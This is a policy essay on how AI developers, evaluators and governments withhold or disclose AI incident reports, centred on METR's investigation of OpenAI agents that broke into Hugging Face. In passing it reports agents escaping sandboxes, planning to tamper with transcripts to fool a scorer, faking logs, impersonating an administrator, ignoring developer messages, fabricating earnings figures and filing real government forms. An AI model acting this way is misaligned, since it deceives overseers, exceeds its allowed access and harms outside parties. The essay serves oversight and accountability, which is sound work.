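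*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, from the AI policy research center GovAI, recommends that evaluators work continuously inside developers and publish detailed reports at least quarterly. A fixed schedule would make it harder for a developer to delay an awkward finding until interest had faded, and people would notice a missing report.

### What an evaluator can vouch for

An evaluator who has read everything can also tell the public whether the omissions matter. When a reader asked about the redactions in METR's 2025 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5, Lucas Sato of METR listed them: details of a checklist of assurances from OpenAI, some longer extracts of the model's reasoning, and some context about an interim report. He added that none had affected METR's conclusions. Such a list is useful even to readers who don't trust METR's judgment, because they can decide for themselves whether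 the omitted material sounds important.

The evaluator must also be free to publish the statement. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) disclosed that Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it. Anthropic did neither, and METR made only minor changes in response to its comments. But if a company vetoes a review, no statement appears, so a series of published reviews marked "no redactions" is weaker evidence of openness than it seems. METR's terms for its November work at Anthropic were better on this point because they let METR disclose whether the company had redacted anything and whether any finding depended significantly on the redacted material.

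### The Hugging Face report

When the investigation of the Hugging Face attack began, OpenAI agreed that METR and Redwood could describe the general scope and terms of their work, but OpenAI could redact any other non-public information. METR's private report to OpenAI quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' raw reasoning. OpenAI limited the public version to 30 quotes, citing intellectual property, so METR paraphrased some of the others. It put the paraphrases in curly braces and added angle brackets where it wasn't sure what an agent had meant.

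METR noted other cuts where they occurred, so readers can judge their importance for themselves. OpenAI removed some figures related to transcript length, part of one agent's name, and some context about how it had trained and used the main model. The name hardly matters, but the training context might matter a lot to another developer wondering whether its own models would behave the same way.

METR and OpenAI agreed on wording to describe the redactions in the report. At the front, METR stated that, apart from the cuts it had noted, "OpenAI redacted no additional information that was important to our conclusions". If important information had been missing and the two could not agree on how to describe it, METR would have used this statement to warn readers.

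A reader can compare some of METR's interpretations with the evidence. METR concluded, for example, that the agents that planned to tamper with their transcripts wanted to fool the automated scorer, not people. It quotes one of them considering a fake log: "If evaluator later collects it, scorer may prioritize it!" The quote supports METR's reading, but a reader can't tell how typical it is. METR estimated that at least 20 percent of the agents expressed clear interest in tampering. Some earlier estimates, which used looser criteria and counted some other ways of interfering with the scorer, came to about 50 percent. Readers without the transcripts can't choose their own definition and count again, so they have to choose between METR's figures.

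The statement about redactions also covers only what OpenAI removed, not some edits METR made in response to OpenAI's comments on the draft's emphasis and tone. METR stands by its conclusions, but admits that worry about discouraging developers from inviting investigators in future affected its judgment calls during drafting, editing and redaction. METR deserves credit for admitting this, but outsiders can't tell which sentences would otherwise have been harsher.

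Cotra argues that readers may have to trust that an evaluator isn't lying, but should not have to trust its judgment on difficult scientific questions. She thinks the Hugging Face report did well by that standard. METR published its methods, though not its prompts or code, and she told careful readers that "your interpretation of what it means is about as good as mine". That seems overstated, since she had access to about 1,300 transcripts and they had thirty raw excerpts. But the public evidence is good enough for an outsider to argue with METR about why the agents attacked.

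OpenAI's limit of thirty excerpts is hard to defend as a protection for the public. A competitor could hardly train a model on a hundred short excerpts. If particular passages would have revealed something sensitive about how OpenAI trains its models, OpenAI could have removed them without capping the total.

### The assessment of Anthropic's research

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is about how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research and development. It doesn't cover an incident, but it is relevant to incident reports because METR worked under similar redaction terms and the result for readers was very different.

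METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic and held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They concluded that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not have surprised them. They guessed that AI accounted for most of the speedup, perhaps 80 percent.

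Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. It described the cuts as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, but some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted removed. Three weeks earlier, Anthropic had said that its evaluators would share evidence as well as conclusions.

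METR gave readers almost the same assurance as in August, that it had described every redaction important to its conclusions. Readers of the Hugging Face report still had much of the evidence, while readers of the Anthropic assessment had descriptions of evidence that was mostly missing. A reader who takes the assurance to mean that little evidence is missing will be badly misled.

The benchmark index is the part that outsiders can examine best. It is Anthropic's version of an index that Epoch AI compiles from many tests. Bot Mutiny reports that METR estimated Anthropic's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. Other reasonable analysis choices gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4, perhaps because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than others. A skeptic can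 use these numbers to argue that the speedup is small.

But METR did not rely mainly on these numbers, and it acknowledged that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Researchers at both METR and Anthropic were quite uncertain how to interpret it. Cotra thinks readers should not have to take this kind of judgment on trust. The problem is worst for predictions. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that METR reported no clear bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further, and that Anthropic had redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) Governments would particularly want to test that claim, but they can't do so without the redacted analysis.

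Anthropic's reason for the cuts has some public value, since the evidence might also speed up careless developers. But an outsider can't tell how much of the redacted material would help a competitor. METR had read everything and could have commented on that, but its statement covers only whether the omissions mattered to its conclusions, not whether they were justified.

### Parliament asks for the full text

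On November 27, 2026, Liam Byrne, chair of the House of Commons committee on business, innovation, science and trade, asked Anthropic to provide the complete report by December 4 or explain each redaction, according to Faisal (2026), in *UK Parliament Demands Anthropic Hand Over Unredacted METR Safety Report*.

Anthropic refused on December 4. In *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, Pip White (2026), the company's head of UK and Ireland, replied that the missing information was highly commercially sensitive and could accelerate other developers. She gave this reason for the redactions as a whole and did not address them individually. She wrote that Anthropic broadly agreed with METR's conclusions and that METR's findings were serious. She also conceded the main drawback of the redactions: "We accept that this makes it hard for others to verify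 METR's work." She called this a trade-off that the company continues to assess.

Byrne (2026) answered the same day in a letter also titled *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*. He accepted that there was a case for keeping commercially sensitive material from the public, but argued that Anthropic could still show it to a parliamentary committee in confidence. He asked for a confidential copy by December 11, and added that Anthropic's reasoning reinforced concerns that AI companies put competition ahead of public safety.

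Byrne is right that White's argument doesn't cover his second request. Information can't accelerate other developers if the committee keeps it secret. Anthropic could reply that committees leak, or that MPs could not interpret the data without expert help. The committee could address both problems by sending a few members and a technical adviser to read the report at Anthropic's offices and leave without a copy, much as the experts in Geneva handed back the flu papers.

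Even then, the public could not check the evidence, but it would have a second opinion from the committee's adviser, whom Anthropic had not chosen. If the adviser thought the redacted material supported METR's estimate, outsiders would have more reason to believe it. If the adviser disagreed, outsiders would know that the conclusion depended on who had read the evidence.

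## Who decides what is withheld, and who can overrule them?

Anthropic decided for itself not to give the British committee its full assessment, and developers usually decide for themselves whether to share incident reports. Some governments can now demand a report, but most of the laws only require developers to inform officials, not the public.

### What companies decide for themselves

Until September 2026, what OpenAI disclosed depended partly on how it had classified the event. It treated the Hugging Face attack as a security incident and announced its role the day after discovering the connection. But it classified its agents' posts on public wikis as research, and confirmed them only after outsiders had found them. SiliconANGLE quotes the company as saying, "Historically, we have treated misalignment largely as a research question". It reported such findings in research publications,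 whenever those were due to come out.

On September 16 OpenAI disclosed six more incidents, the earliest from the previous October (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new AI safety incidents*). One unreleased model wrote instructions in its own working summaries to ignore messages from its developer. Another searched public code repositories for leaked keys, then made up earnings figures when it couldn't get the real ones.

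OpenAI also announced deadlines for future cases. Any employee can flag a suspected incident for the safety and alignment teams to review. If a case is ready to disclose, OpenAI promises to publish within six business days, or within 12 if the case needs a minor investigation. Complex cases involving third parties will generally take longer, and Fried and Sabin report no deadline for those. OpenAI may publish an initial notice before it finishes investigating, but security, legal and responsible-disclosure obligations can delay the details.

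The policy is therefore weakest where outsiders have the most at stake. The Medicare breach, which OpenAI took a month to report to the Australian government, would presumably have gone on the slow track. In such cases the victim may need to repair something before the public hears about it, which is a decent reason for a longer deadline but not for having no deadline at all.

An employee who wants to disclose an incident and is overruled can appeal to senior leadership. Those leaders have the most to lose from an embarrassing disclosure, and Fried and Sabin mention no appeal to anyone outside the company. Senior leaders may also know less than their staff. OpenAI found that one of its teams had seen in late May that agents were using a message board, but the leaders who handled the July response did not know the board existed or how much it mattered. Letting any employee flag a case is probably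 the most useful part of the policy.

A deadline also starts only when someone notices the incident. In October, Anthropic disclosed that one of its models had sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police. The model sent the tip in July, Anthropic detected it in late September, and the police were told in early October, according to Hoefer (2026, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*). A strict rule on prompt notice could have shortened only the last few days of that delay.

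Other companies can set different thresholds for disclosure. Google kept quiet about the Gemini break-ins because it judged that they did no harm, whereas OpenAI now says it favors disclosure even when an incident's significance is uncertain. Developers including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI have also agreed to share some information with one another about exploitable flaws, unauthorized access to models, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, found it unclear how the companies carry out or use this agreement.

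### What three US states require

California, New York and Illinois have laws that require frontier developers to report "critical safety incidents". The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, came first, and the other two states copied its definition. An incident qualifies if it fits any of these descriptions:

- Someone gains unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or copies them out, and this results in death or bodily injury.
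- A catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm.
- Loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury.
- A frontier model uses deception against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside a test designed to elicit the behavior, and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

A "catastrophic risk" is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only incidents in which the model helps someone make or release a weapon of mass destruction, carries out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades control.

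New York's version is the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, whose final text is *S. 8828*. Illinois has the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315). Except for the 72-hour deadline, the Illinois details below come from the version the state Senate passed before the bill became law.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027 |
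| Who gets the report | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The emergency management agency and the attorney general |
| Deadline | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the developer has good reason to believe an incident occurred | 72 hours, on the same basis |
| Deadline if lives are in imminent danger | 24 hours, to a suitable authority | Same | Same |
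| Can the public request the report? | No | No | No |
| Anonymized summary of incidents | Yearly from 2027 | Yearly from 2028 | Yearly from 2029 |

The reports can be very short. California's form asks for the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, "a short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved the developer's internal use of a model. Members of the public can also file reports through Cal OES's California Cybersecurity Integration Center, but officials are required to review only developers' reports.

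All three states exempt incident reports from their public records laws. California's constitution requires legislators to justify such an exemption, and they argued that publishing a report might endanger people or make it harder to respond to the incident. That is a good reason to withhold details of an unfixed flaw, but not the date of the incident or a plain statement of what happened. The exemption also has no end date, so it still applies long after the response is over.

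The same laws require large developers to publish their safety frameworks and summaries of their risk assessments. Developers may redact these documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full text for five years. The state, however, can withhold an entire incident report from the public without explaining why any part of it is dangerous.

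California officials may send reports to the legislature, the governor and the federal government. CalMatters (2025) notes that even legislators may receive versions redacted to hide what companies call trade secrets. New York's office can also share reports with other government bodies, and the shared reports stay exempt from public requests.

Only the attorney general can sue to enforce these duties in California and New York. A large developer that fails to report an incident can face a penalty of up to $1 million in either state, or up to $3 million for later violations in New York. Outsiders may not learn whether anyone is investigating a complaint. When a watchdog alleged in early 2026 that OpenAI had violated SB 53 in releasing a coding model, the California attorney general's office told Fortune (2026) that it could neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

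Illinois adds an independent audit starting in 2028. In the Senate's version, auditors can see the unredacted text of everything a developer publishes under the act, though the developer may require them to read it on its premises and forbid them to take notes. The developer then gives state officials a redacted copy of the audit report, so a private firm that the developer chose and paid may see more than the attorney general does. The audit covers the developer's compliance with its safety framework and publication duties. Incident reporting is in a separate section of the act.

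### Why the Hugging Face attack didn't count

Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services testified at a California legislative hearing on August 10 that the attack on Hugging Face "did not meet the threshold" for a report. His office later told Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, that SB 53 was not meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable.

Three of the four descriptions did not fit, because nobody died or was injured and the damage was nowhere near $1 billion. The fourth concerns deception, and the law excludes tests designed to elicit the deceptive behavior. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* says this expressly excludes the kind of test OpenAI was running. That reading seems too broad, because ExploitGym was designed to measure hacking. Arnold and Llerena share this narrower reading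 and think the deception condition was arguably met.

They were less sure that the agents had deceived OpenAI, since the facts public in July also fit agents that had simply used every available means to finish a task. They thought the increase in catastrophic risk was the hardest condition to meet. A break-in that caused little financial harm and no injuries falls far short of 50 deaths, even if it shows that a model can carry out an attack on its own.

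Snow testified 16 days before METR and OpenAI published their long reports. The evidence of faked records and planned tampering in those reports strengthens the argument that deception occurred, though the faking seems to have been confined to small tests. It gives less support to the claim that a catastrophe had become more likely. Snow's conclusion may well have been right, but the state reached it before the best evidence was public.

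Arnold and Llerena object that the definition is circular. Officials often can't tell whether an agent was deceptive or shows an increased risk until somebody has investigated, and the report is supposed to provide the information needed to start that investigation. Arnold and Llerena would require a report whenever an event is likely to change what the government or the public understands about the risks, such as an unexpected security failure or a sign of advanced ability in hacking or biology.

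Fischer and Presta said in late November that no breakout so far had clearly met the states' threshold. California's first anonymized summary, due from January 2027, could therefore leave out every break-in of 2026. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the legislative committee that held the August hearing, said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with the law. Attorney General Rob Bonta has announced an investigation of the attack, which gives the state another way to get the facts.

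### The European Union

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report "serious incidents" to the AI Office without undue delay. Fischer and Presta doubt that the act's definition covers the Hugging Face attack, which didn't kill or injure anyone, disrupt critical infrastructure, infringe fundamental rights or seriously damage property. The European Commission has said that cybersecurity breaches count, but its guidance isn't binding.

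OpenAI has also signed the EU's voluntary code of practice, which sets firmer deadlines. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* says companies must report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of becoming aware of it, and serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment within 15. These reports go to the AI Office and national authorities, not to the public. Agents posting on a dormant wiki don't clearly fit any of these categories, so even this code left OpenAI to decide whether to disclose the incident.

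Article 78 of the act requires officials to protect the confidential information they obtain, including trade secrets. Arnold and Llerena point out that it also lets the Commission share such information with governments outside the EU that have signed confidentiality agreements. In principle, a US agency could learn from the Commission what an American company had not told the US government.

The AI Office judged OpenAI's report of the attack insufficient and opened an investigation, according to Fischer and Presta. They may be referring to a preliminary stage, because Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on December 4 that the Commission was planning formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, possibly that month. The Next Web reported in October that the Commission had asked both companies how they contain and test their models, and that some lawyers think the act doesn't cover such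 testing because of an exemption for research. If the lawyers are right, the EU would have much the same gap as California, since most of the known break-ins happened during tests.

Even so, this is the clearest case in 2026 of an outside body telling a developer that its account was inadequate. The Commission can fine a company up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover, but the public benefits only if the Commission publishes its findings.

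### Washington

In October 2026 the White House tried to get developers to report incidents, though no federal law clearly required them to. Anthropic had just disclosed that a model, told to fill in a practice copy of a government form, had found the real form on a State Department website and filed 20 incomplete visa applications, none of which the department processed. The White House's new task force on advanced AI, the Super Intelligence Force, then said that developers "must immediately disclose" incidents and quickly remedy any harm, as Hoefer recounts.

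A few days later the task force asked Emil Michael, who oversees research and engineering at the Department of War, to work out how companies should report such incidents to federal officials. Nothing in Hoefer's account suggests that the public would see these reports. Without a statute behind the word "must," compliance depends mostly on how much companies fear displeasing the administration. That fear may be strong, but it can weaken if the mood or the president changes.

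The next day, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the NSA, and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published voluntary practices for handling incidents that occur while developers train and test agents. The agencies define a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed it to take, and those actions compromise the policies, controls or security measures that limit its task or keep humans in charge. An incident counts even if it affects nobody outside the company. The agencies also want to hear about near misses, and they ask developers to preserve evidence, keep logs that are hard to tamper with, and look for root causes before resuming work.

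The visa applications seem to count as a control incident under this definition, and the Hugging Face attack certainly does. Neither fits the states' definition. Reporting is therefore compulsory only under the narrow definition and voluntary under the broad one, which is roughly the opposite of what would bring in the most useful reports.

State law could change that by making federal practices binding on developers that choose to follow them. SB 53 lets California accept a federal guidance document in place of its own reporting rules if the federal standard is at least as strict. A developer that chooses the federal standard and then fails to meet it breaks California law. New York has a similar provision but requires a copy of each federal report. California has no such requirement, so it could end up with less information than before.

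The federal government also has a framework for testing frontier models and deciding which ones companies can release, and has kept nearly all of it secret. Protect Democracy, a nonprofit legal group, requested the records and sued for them. Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, describes the first response as 132 pages, almost entirely redacted. He learned little from them except that two senior White House technology officials had taken part in the discussions. The group's lead counsel, Deana El-Mallawany, called this kind of secrecy "fertile ground for corruption and autocratic abuse".

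Some of that secrecy is easy to defend, because a developer that knew the exact test questions could train its model to pass them, and a good test of hacking ability may contain working attacks. But these reasons don't justify hiding who makes the decision or what standard a model has to meet. The framework also affects incident reports. If officials approve a model in secret and it later breaks into someone's systems, a report of the incident will embarrass the officials as well as the developer, and outsiders won't be able to tell whether the officials missed something.

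Protect Democracy can at least ask a judge to review the redactions, because federal law lets people sue over a refused records request. California, New York and Illinois have largely removed that option for the reports companies file with them.

### Comparing the deciders

| Who decides | What they know | What they gain from secrecy | Who can overrule them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Nearly everything, if the right people hear of it | Reputation, market position, legal protection | In most cases, nobody outside the company |
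| Affected party | The damage to its own systems, if it noticed | Less embarrassment, fewer new attacks | Regulators, where breach-notification laws apply |
| Regulator | What the developer sends or can be made to hand over | Less blame for missing a danger, easier relations with companies | Courts and legislatures |
| Security agency | Foreign threats, often from secret sources | Flaws it could exploit itself | Courts and legislatures, if they get to see the evidence |
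| Court | What the two sides submit | Very little | Higher courts |
| Legislature | What others tell it | Usually little | Courts and voters |

The developer knows the most about an incident but also gains the most from secrecy, which is the main argument against letting it decide alone. The affected party is the best natural check on the developer because it can speak without anyone's permission. Hugging Face, for example, announced the break-in five days before OpenAI did. But a victim can only report a break-in it knows about, and two of the companies that Anthropic's models broke into had not noticed anything.

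A regulator can require answers and keep trade secrets confidential, but it can also be understaffed or too friendly with the companies it oversees. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* compares nine safety-critical industries, partly on whether reports go to a regulator or to an agency without regulatory powers. American pilots report to NASA partly because it can't punish them. An AI developer might likewise be more candid with an agency that can't fine it, but that agency couldn't demand more information when a report lacks detail.

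A security agency is the best judge of whether a hostile government could use a detail, but it is less suited to deciding what the public needs to know. The NSA spies on foreign networks and can use unfixed flaws in widely used software to do so, so it would have mixed motives about a report describing one. Outside researchers would also find its judgment hard to dispute, as cryptographers did in the 1970s.

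Courts have the least to gain from secrecy, but they are slow and act only when somebody sues. Legislatures can hold private hearings and change the law, but their informal requests are easy to refuse. Mission Local reports that members of Congress demanded key records from OpenAI "to little avail". A letter from individual members has no legal force, and a committee can issue a subpoena only if enough of its members agree.

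The decision probably shouldn't rest with any one party. Only the developer can make the initial decision about what to withhold, since it alone has the transcripts on the first day. The current system mostly lacks a second reader who has the full text and the power to order part of it published. The states receive too little information to fill that role, and the evaluators who read the Hugging Face transcripts had no power to order publication.

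### GovAI's proposals, and the objections

Two days after OpenAI announced its deadlines, GovAI published Zaheed Kara's policy brief *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, which makes seven recommendations for state and EU law. Kara recommends that compulsory reporting cover near misses, as well as incidents during training, testing and internal use. Independent investigators should examine sufficiently serious cases. Developers should have to preserve specified data, and it should be easier to trace an agent to the company running it. Governments should try out safe harbors, which give limited legal protection to companies that report early and candidly. Developers should also have to plan repairs, and someone should check that they make them and that other companies learn the lessons.

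The first two changes would cover most of the 2026 cases. Independent investigation would address another form of withholding, which redaction rules miss: a developer can limit what investigators examine. Mission Local notes that METR and Redwood agreed to study only June 26 to July 13, although OpenAI had detected irregular activity in May. They also agreed not to assess OpenAI's safeguards or its response, so there was no passage on those subjects to redact.

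None of the seven recommendations gives the public a right to read a report, so a government could adopt them all and still keep every incident secret. GovAI wants the lessons shared across the industry, but that could happen in private.

The objection that mandatory reporting takes up engineers' time during an emergency is fairly easy to answer. Arnold and Llerena suggest a simple notice first and a fuller report once the company has dealt with the incident. They also accept that many less urgent events could go into periodic reports.

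The volume of reports is a harder problem. One OpenAI test involved tens of thousands of agents, and a rule that covered every near miss could overwhelm a small state office. Shorter reports would help, but somebody would still have to read them and notice the one that matters. Thallam (2026), in *With Mythos, a Fable as Old as Time*, argues that the recent failures came from badly built test environments and that years-old security standards would have prevented them. On that view, enforcing the standards might do more good than collecting reports, although Thallam also thinks Congress could plausibly set up a reporting system.

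Companies worry most about legal exposure because, as Hoefer points out, a candid report could help a plaintiff or prosecutor. IAPS's *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, an earlier proposal from a policy institute, recommended safe harbors for this reason. It also suggested that developers pay a deposit and get it back in stages for taking part in good faith. The exposure may be smaller than companies fear, at least in criminal law. Fischer and Presta explain that the main US hacking statute requires proof that someone intended the unauthorized access, which is hard to show when an agent acted on its own. A safe harbor could go too far if it stopped victims from suing over the damage itself.

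The objection most likely to last is that companies can avoid having to report incidents by not looking for them. California's 15-day deadline, for example, starts when a developer discovers an incident. Anthropic found its three break-ins only because it searched its past test runs. Under a broader law, it would have had to report all three, while a competitor that didn't search would have had nothing to report. It would help to require companies to preserve their data, so that an investigator could search it later, and to protect companies that find their own mistakes. A law could also require companies to search, but a regulator would then have to judge whether a company had searched millions of pages of transcripts thoroughly enough.

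## How does secrecy affect outside researchers?

The people who discovered OpenAI's agents on an abandoned German wiki could investigate without OpenAI's permission because the wiki's edit history was public. They could show, for example, that the agents had registered a near-copy of an administrator's username, with a Cyrillic letter in place of the Latin "e". But they couldn't explain why, and wrote that the agents had used such tricks "for unknown reasons" (quoted in Moody, 2026, *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”*). OpenAI has any reasons the agents wrote down.

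### What it takes to check an account

An outside researcher who wants to check a developer's account needs complete transcripts, a way to test explanations, and the freedom to publish. METR and Redwood's investigation of the Hugging Face attack shows what difference each one makes.

The investigators received about 80 transcripts on their first visit in late July, and about 200 more later. OpenAI had found these by searching for signs of the intrusion. During their second visit, the investigators took 15 messages about the attack and searched their transcripts for the agents that had written them, but found only three. OpenAI repeated the check with about 300 messages and estimated that the set contained roughly 30 percent of the relevant activity. It then supplied a much larger set, which METR believes covers a bit over 90 percent of what the agents did on the main message board.

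The first set could have misled the investigators even though every transcript in it was genuine. Transcripts that a company selects for signs of an attack can't show how many agents saw the message board and left Hugging Face alone.

To test an explanation, a researcher has to change one condition and run the agents again. METR couldn't test whether the agents would still have attacked if every task had been possible, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted the prototype that made up about 95 percent of the attackers. OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't use it either. Locking away a model that has broken into another company is a sensible precaution, but it prevents anyone from testing what caused the attack. OpenAI could have run agreed experiments for METR without handing over the model. Anthropic did something similar for itself when it simulated the Mythos 5 incident.

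Freedom to publish also gives an investigator some bargaining power. On August 3, METR asked for broader data but offered to proceed with what it had if it could describe the gaps. OpenAI accepted because collecting more would take substantial time. In its next draft, METR warned that it could be missing important events. Five days later, OpenAI invited the investigators back to read a fuller set of data. METR doesn't say that the warning caused this, but OpenAI had a reason to avoid a published report that described its data as incomplete.

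### Working on the developer's terms

OpenAI planned to give the investigators two days on its premises but allowed six, over three visits. It chose the period they could study, June 26 to July 13, and agreed on seven questions with them. Six of the questions resembled ones METR had already proposed for investigations of this kind. OpenAI asked for the seventh, which was whether the ExploitGym benchmark had contributed to the behavior. That question was worth asking, though the answer could also shift some of the blame from OpenAI to the benchmark.

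The agreement didn't cover whether the attack was part of a broader pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, or how their training had produced the behavior. One researcher told the investigators that OpenAI had trained agents to collaborate in certain cases, which could explain why these agents took assignments from one another. METR couldn't pursue this because it was out of scope.

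METR took no payment, but OpenAI gave it about $400,000 in free computing credits. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol read most of the transcripts, and the same model accounted for about 5 percent of the agents in the attack. METR found that the model often adopted the perspective of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to Hugging Face under an innocuous description, and the model's summary didn't make clear that this was deceptive. METR saw no sign that the model was lying, but couldn't rule it out.

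METR also depends on developers to invite it back, which helps explain why, as it admits, concern about future access affected how it drafted the report. OpenAI could have this effect without threatening anyone, because it could decline to invite METR next time.

Two members of Congress criticized the terms. One of them, Representative Greg Casar, had asked OpenAI in August to release its logs. OpenAI referred him to material that was already public, including METR's report. Casar (2026) answered on September 2 that giving "hand-picked investigators six days of supervised access is not public release". He listed unanswered questions, such as how many times OpenAI's models had reached the internet without authorization during training or testing. As his complaint suggests, limited access lets a company cite a narrow investigation as a reason not to answer broader questions.

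A week later, Senator Richard Blumenthal wrote to OpenAI, citing a *New York Times* report that the company had let the auditors see data from only one week. The agreed period was 18 days, but nearly all the transcripts METR read were from July 7 or later, so the senator's description is close to what happened. Blumenthal (2026) asked whether OpenAI had denied the investigators anything they requested and argued that audits should be mandatory.

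Evaluators have tried to set a higher standard. More than 100 people signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter dated September 18. It calls for evaluators to keep full editorial control, disclose the terms of their access, and accept no reward that depends on their findings. It also calls for each company to admit several evaluation organizations and let them publish their disagreements. METR's August investigation met the conditions on disclosure and payment. But OpenAI could redact the report and limited how many of the agents' thoughts METR could quote, which is hard to reconcile with full editorial control.

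METR nevertheless calls the exercise "an excellent precedent", and there is a good case for that. No law clearly required OpenAI to give outsiders access. It shared more than a thousand unredacted transcripts while it was still investigating the attack itself, and the result corrected the public account of the agents' motive. By November, METR had spent eleven weeks at Anthropic and Apollo had announced a four-month assessment at OpenAI. Public pressure after the attack may explain this later access better than METR's example does. The August terms were too narrow to show whether OpenAI's safeguards were adequate, and a company that offered only those terms today would be offering less than its competitors do.

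### Cotra's argument for public evidence

Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR investigators, made a broader argument in her September essay, which she wrote for herself and not for METR. She thinks outside investigators should mainly produce new evidence and publish as much of it as they can, rather than start by verifying companies' safety claims. In her view, those claims are mostly too vague to prove or disprove, and there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control. She wants the industry to develop shared technical standards eventually, but thinks people first need to know how large the risk is now, what each company does about it, and how well that works.

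She expects three benefits. Companies could copy one another's safety methods and test them on their own models. Scientists outside the companies could join the debate, and they would probably favor more caution because they would suffer from a catastrophe but gain less than the companies from rapid progress. Readers could also judge the evaluators. If an evaluator publishes only a verdict, readers can't tell a careful investigation from a friendly one, and companies can choose the friendly evaluators.

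The most obvious argument for secrecy is that detailed evidence can help other developers move faster, which is the reason Anthropic gave when it redacted METR's assessment. Cotra accepts that protecting intellectual property will prevent complete openness. The argument is strong for withholding training methods, but much weaker for withholding evidence about what agents did and why the monitoring missed it.

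*Focus transparency on risk reports, not safety cases* proposes that a company publish a policy limiting redactions to dangerous information and to intellectual property that has little bearing on risk. Outside reviewers with no conflict of interest would then say publicly whether the company followed the policy and whether the redactions removed key evidence. This compromise is more realistic than full openness, and METR already does part of it in its statements about redactions. But readers would still have to trust the reviewers' judgment about which evidence was important, and experts in a young science often disagree about that.

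There may also be few outsiders who would use the evidence. Analyzing the Hugging Face transcripts took three investigators, hundreds of thousands of dollars' worth of computing, and long conversations with nine OpenAI researchers. Few university groups could repeat that work, but the rest could still examine a sample, or apply their own definition of transcript tampering and count the agents that did it.

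A last objection is that governments may have to act before this science matures. If METR read everything and privately concluded that a model was too dangerous to run, a government would be foolish to wait for a public debate about methods. Private judgment therefore has some value in an emergency. This doesn't really conflict with Cotra's argument, which is about how to develop lasting standards.

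AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* explains why its author no longer thinks openness would make matters worse by encouraging rivals to race. He now expects them to race about as hard anyway, and foreign governments to learn the secrets by spying. AGI is AI that matches the best humans at every cognitive task, and he worries that under secrecy a few dozen people would decide whether such a system was safe. He guesses that openness would bring 10 to 1,000 times more brainpower to the question. That range is too wide to support much, but the worry about a small group checking its own work applies to incident reports too.

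### What wartime secrecy did to invention

It is hard to measure how much secrecy slows AI safety research, because nobody can observe research that didn't happen. The US patent system provides a rough historical test. During the Second World War, the Patent Office issued more than 11,000 secrecy orders like the one George Davida received in 1978, or about one for every 25 patent applications. They covered inventions that included radar and synthetic rubber. The office issued an order if any of four reviewing agencies recommended secrecy, but all four had to agree to lift it. Nearly all the remaining orders ended on November 30, 1945.

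An invention filed in 1940 therefore usually stayed secret much longer than one filed in 1945. Gross (2022), in *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation*, used this difference to estimate how secrecy affected later inventions. He compared how often later patents cited secret patents and other patents of the same type and year, then checked whether the gap depended on how long the secrecy lasted. This design matters because officials had chosen the more important inventions for secrecy, so a simple comparison would have made secrecy look beneficial.

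Among companies and inventors outside the government's wartime research program, secret patents filed in 1945 were nearly 15 percent more likely to be cited later than those filed in 1940, after these adjustments. Gross found no such pattern for inventions that officials had reviewed but left public, which suggests that secrecy caused the difference. The gap was largest in citations from patents that other inventors filed three to four years later, then faded. People did eventually build on the secret inventions, but secrecy seems to have prevented a generation of follow-on work.

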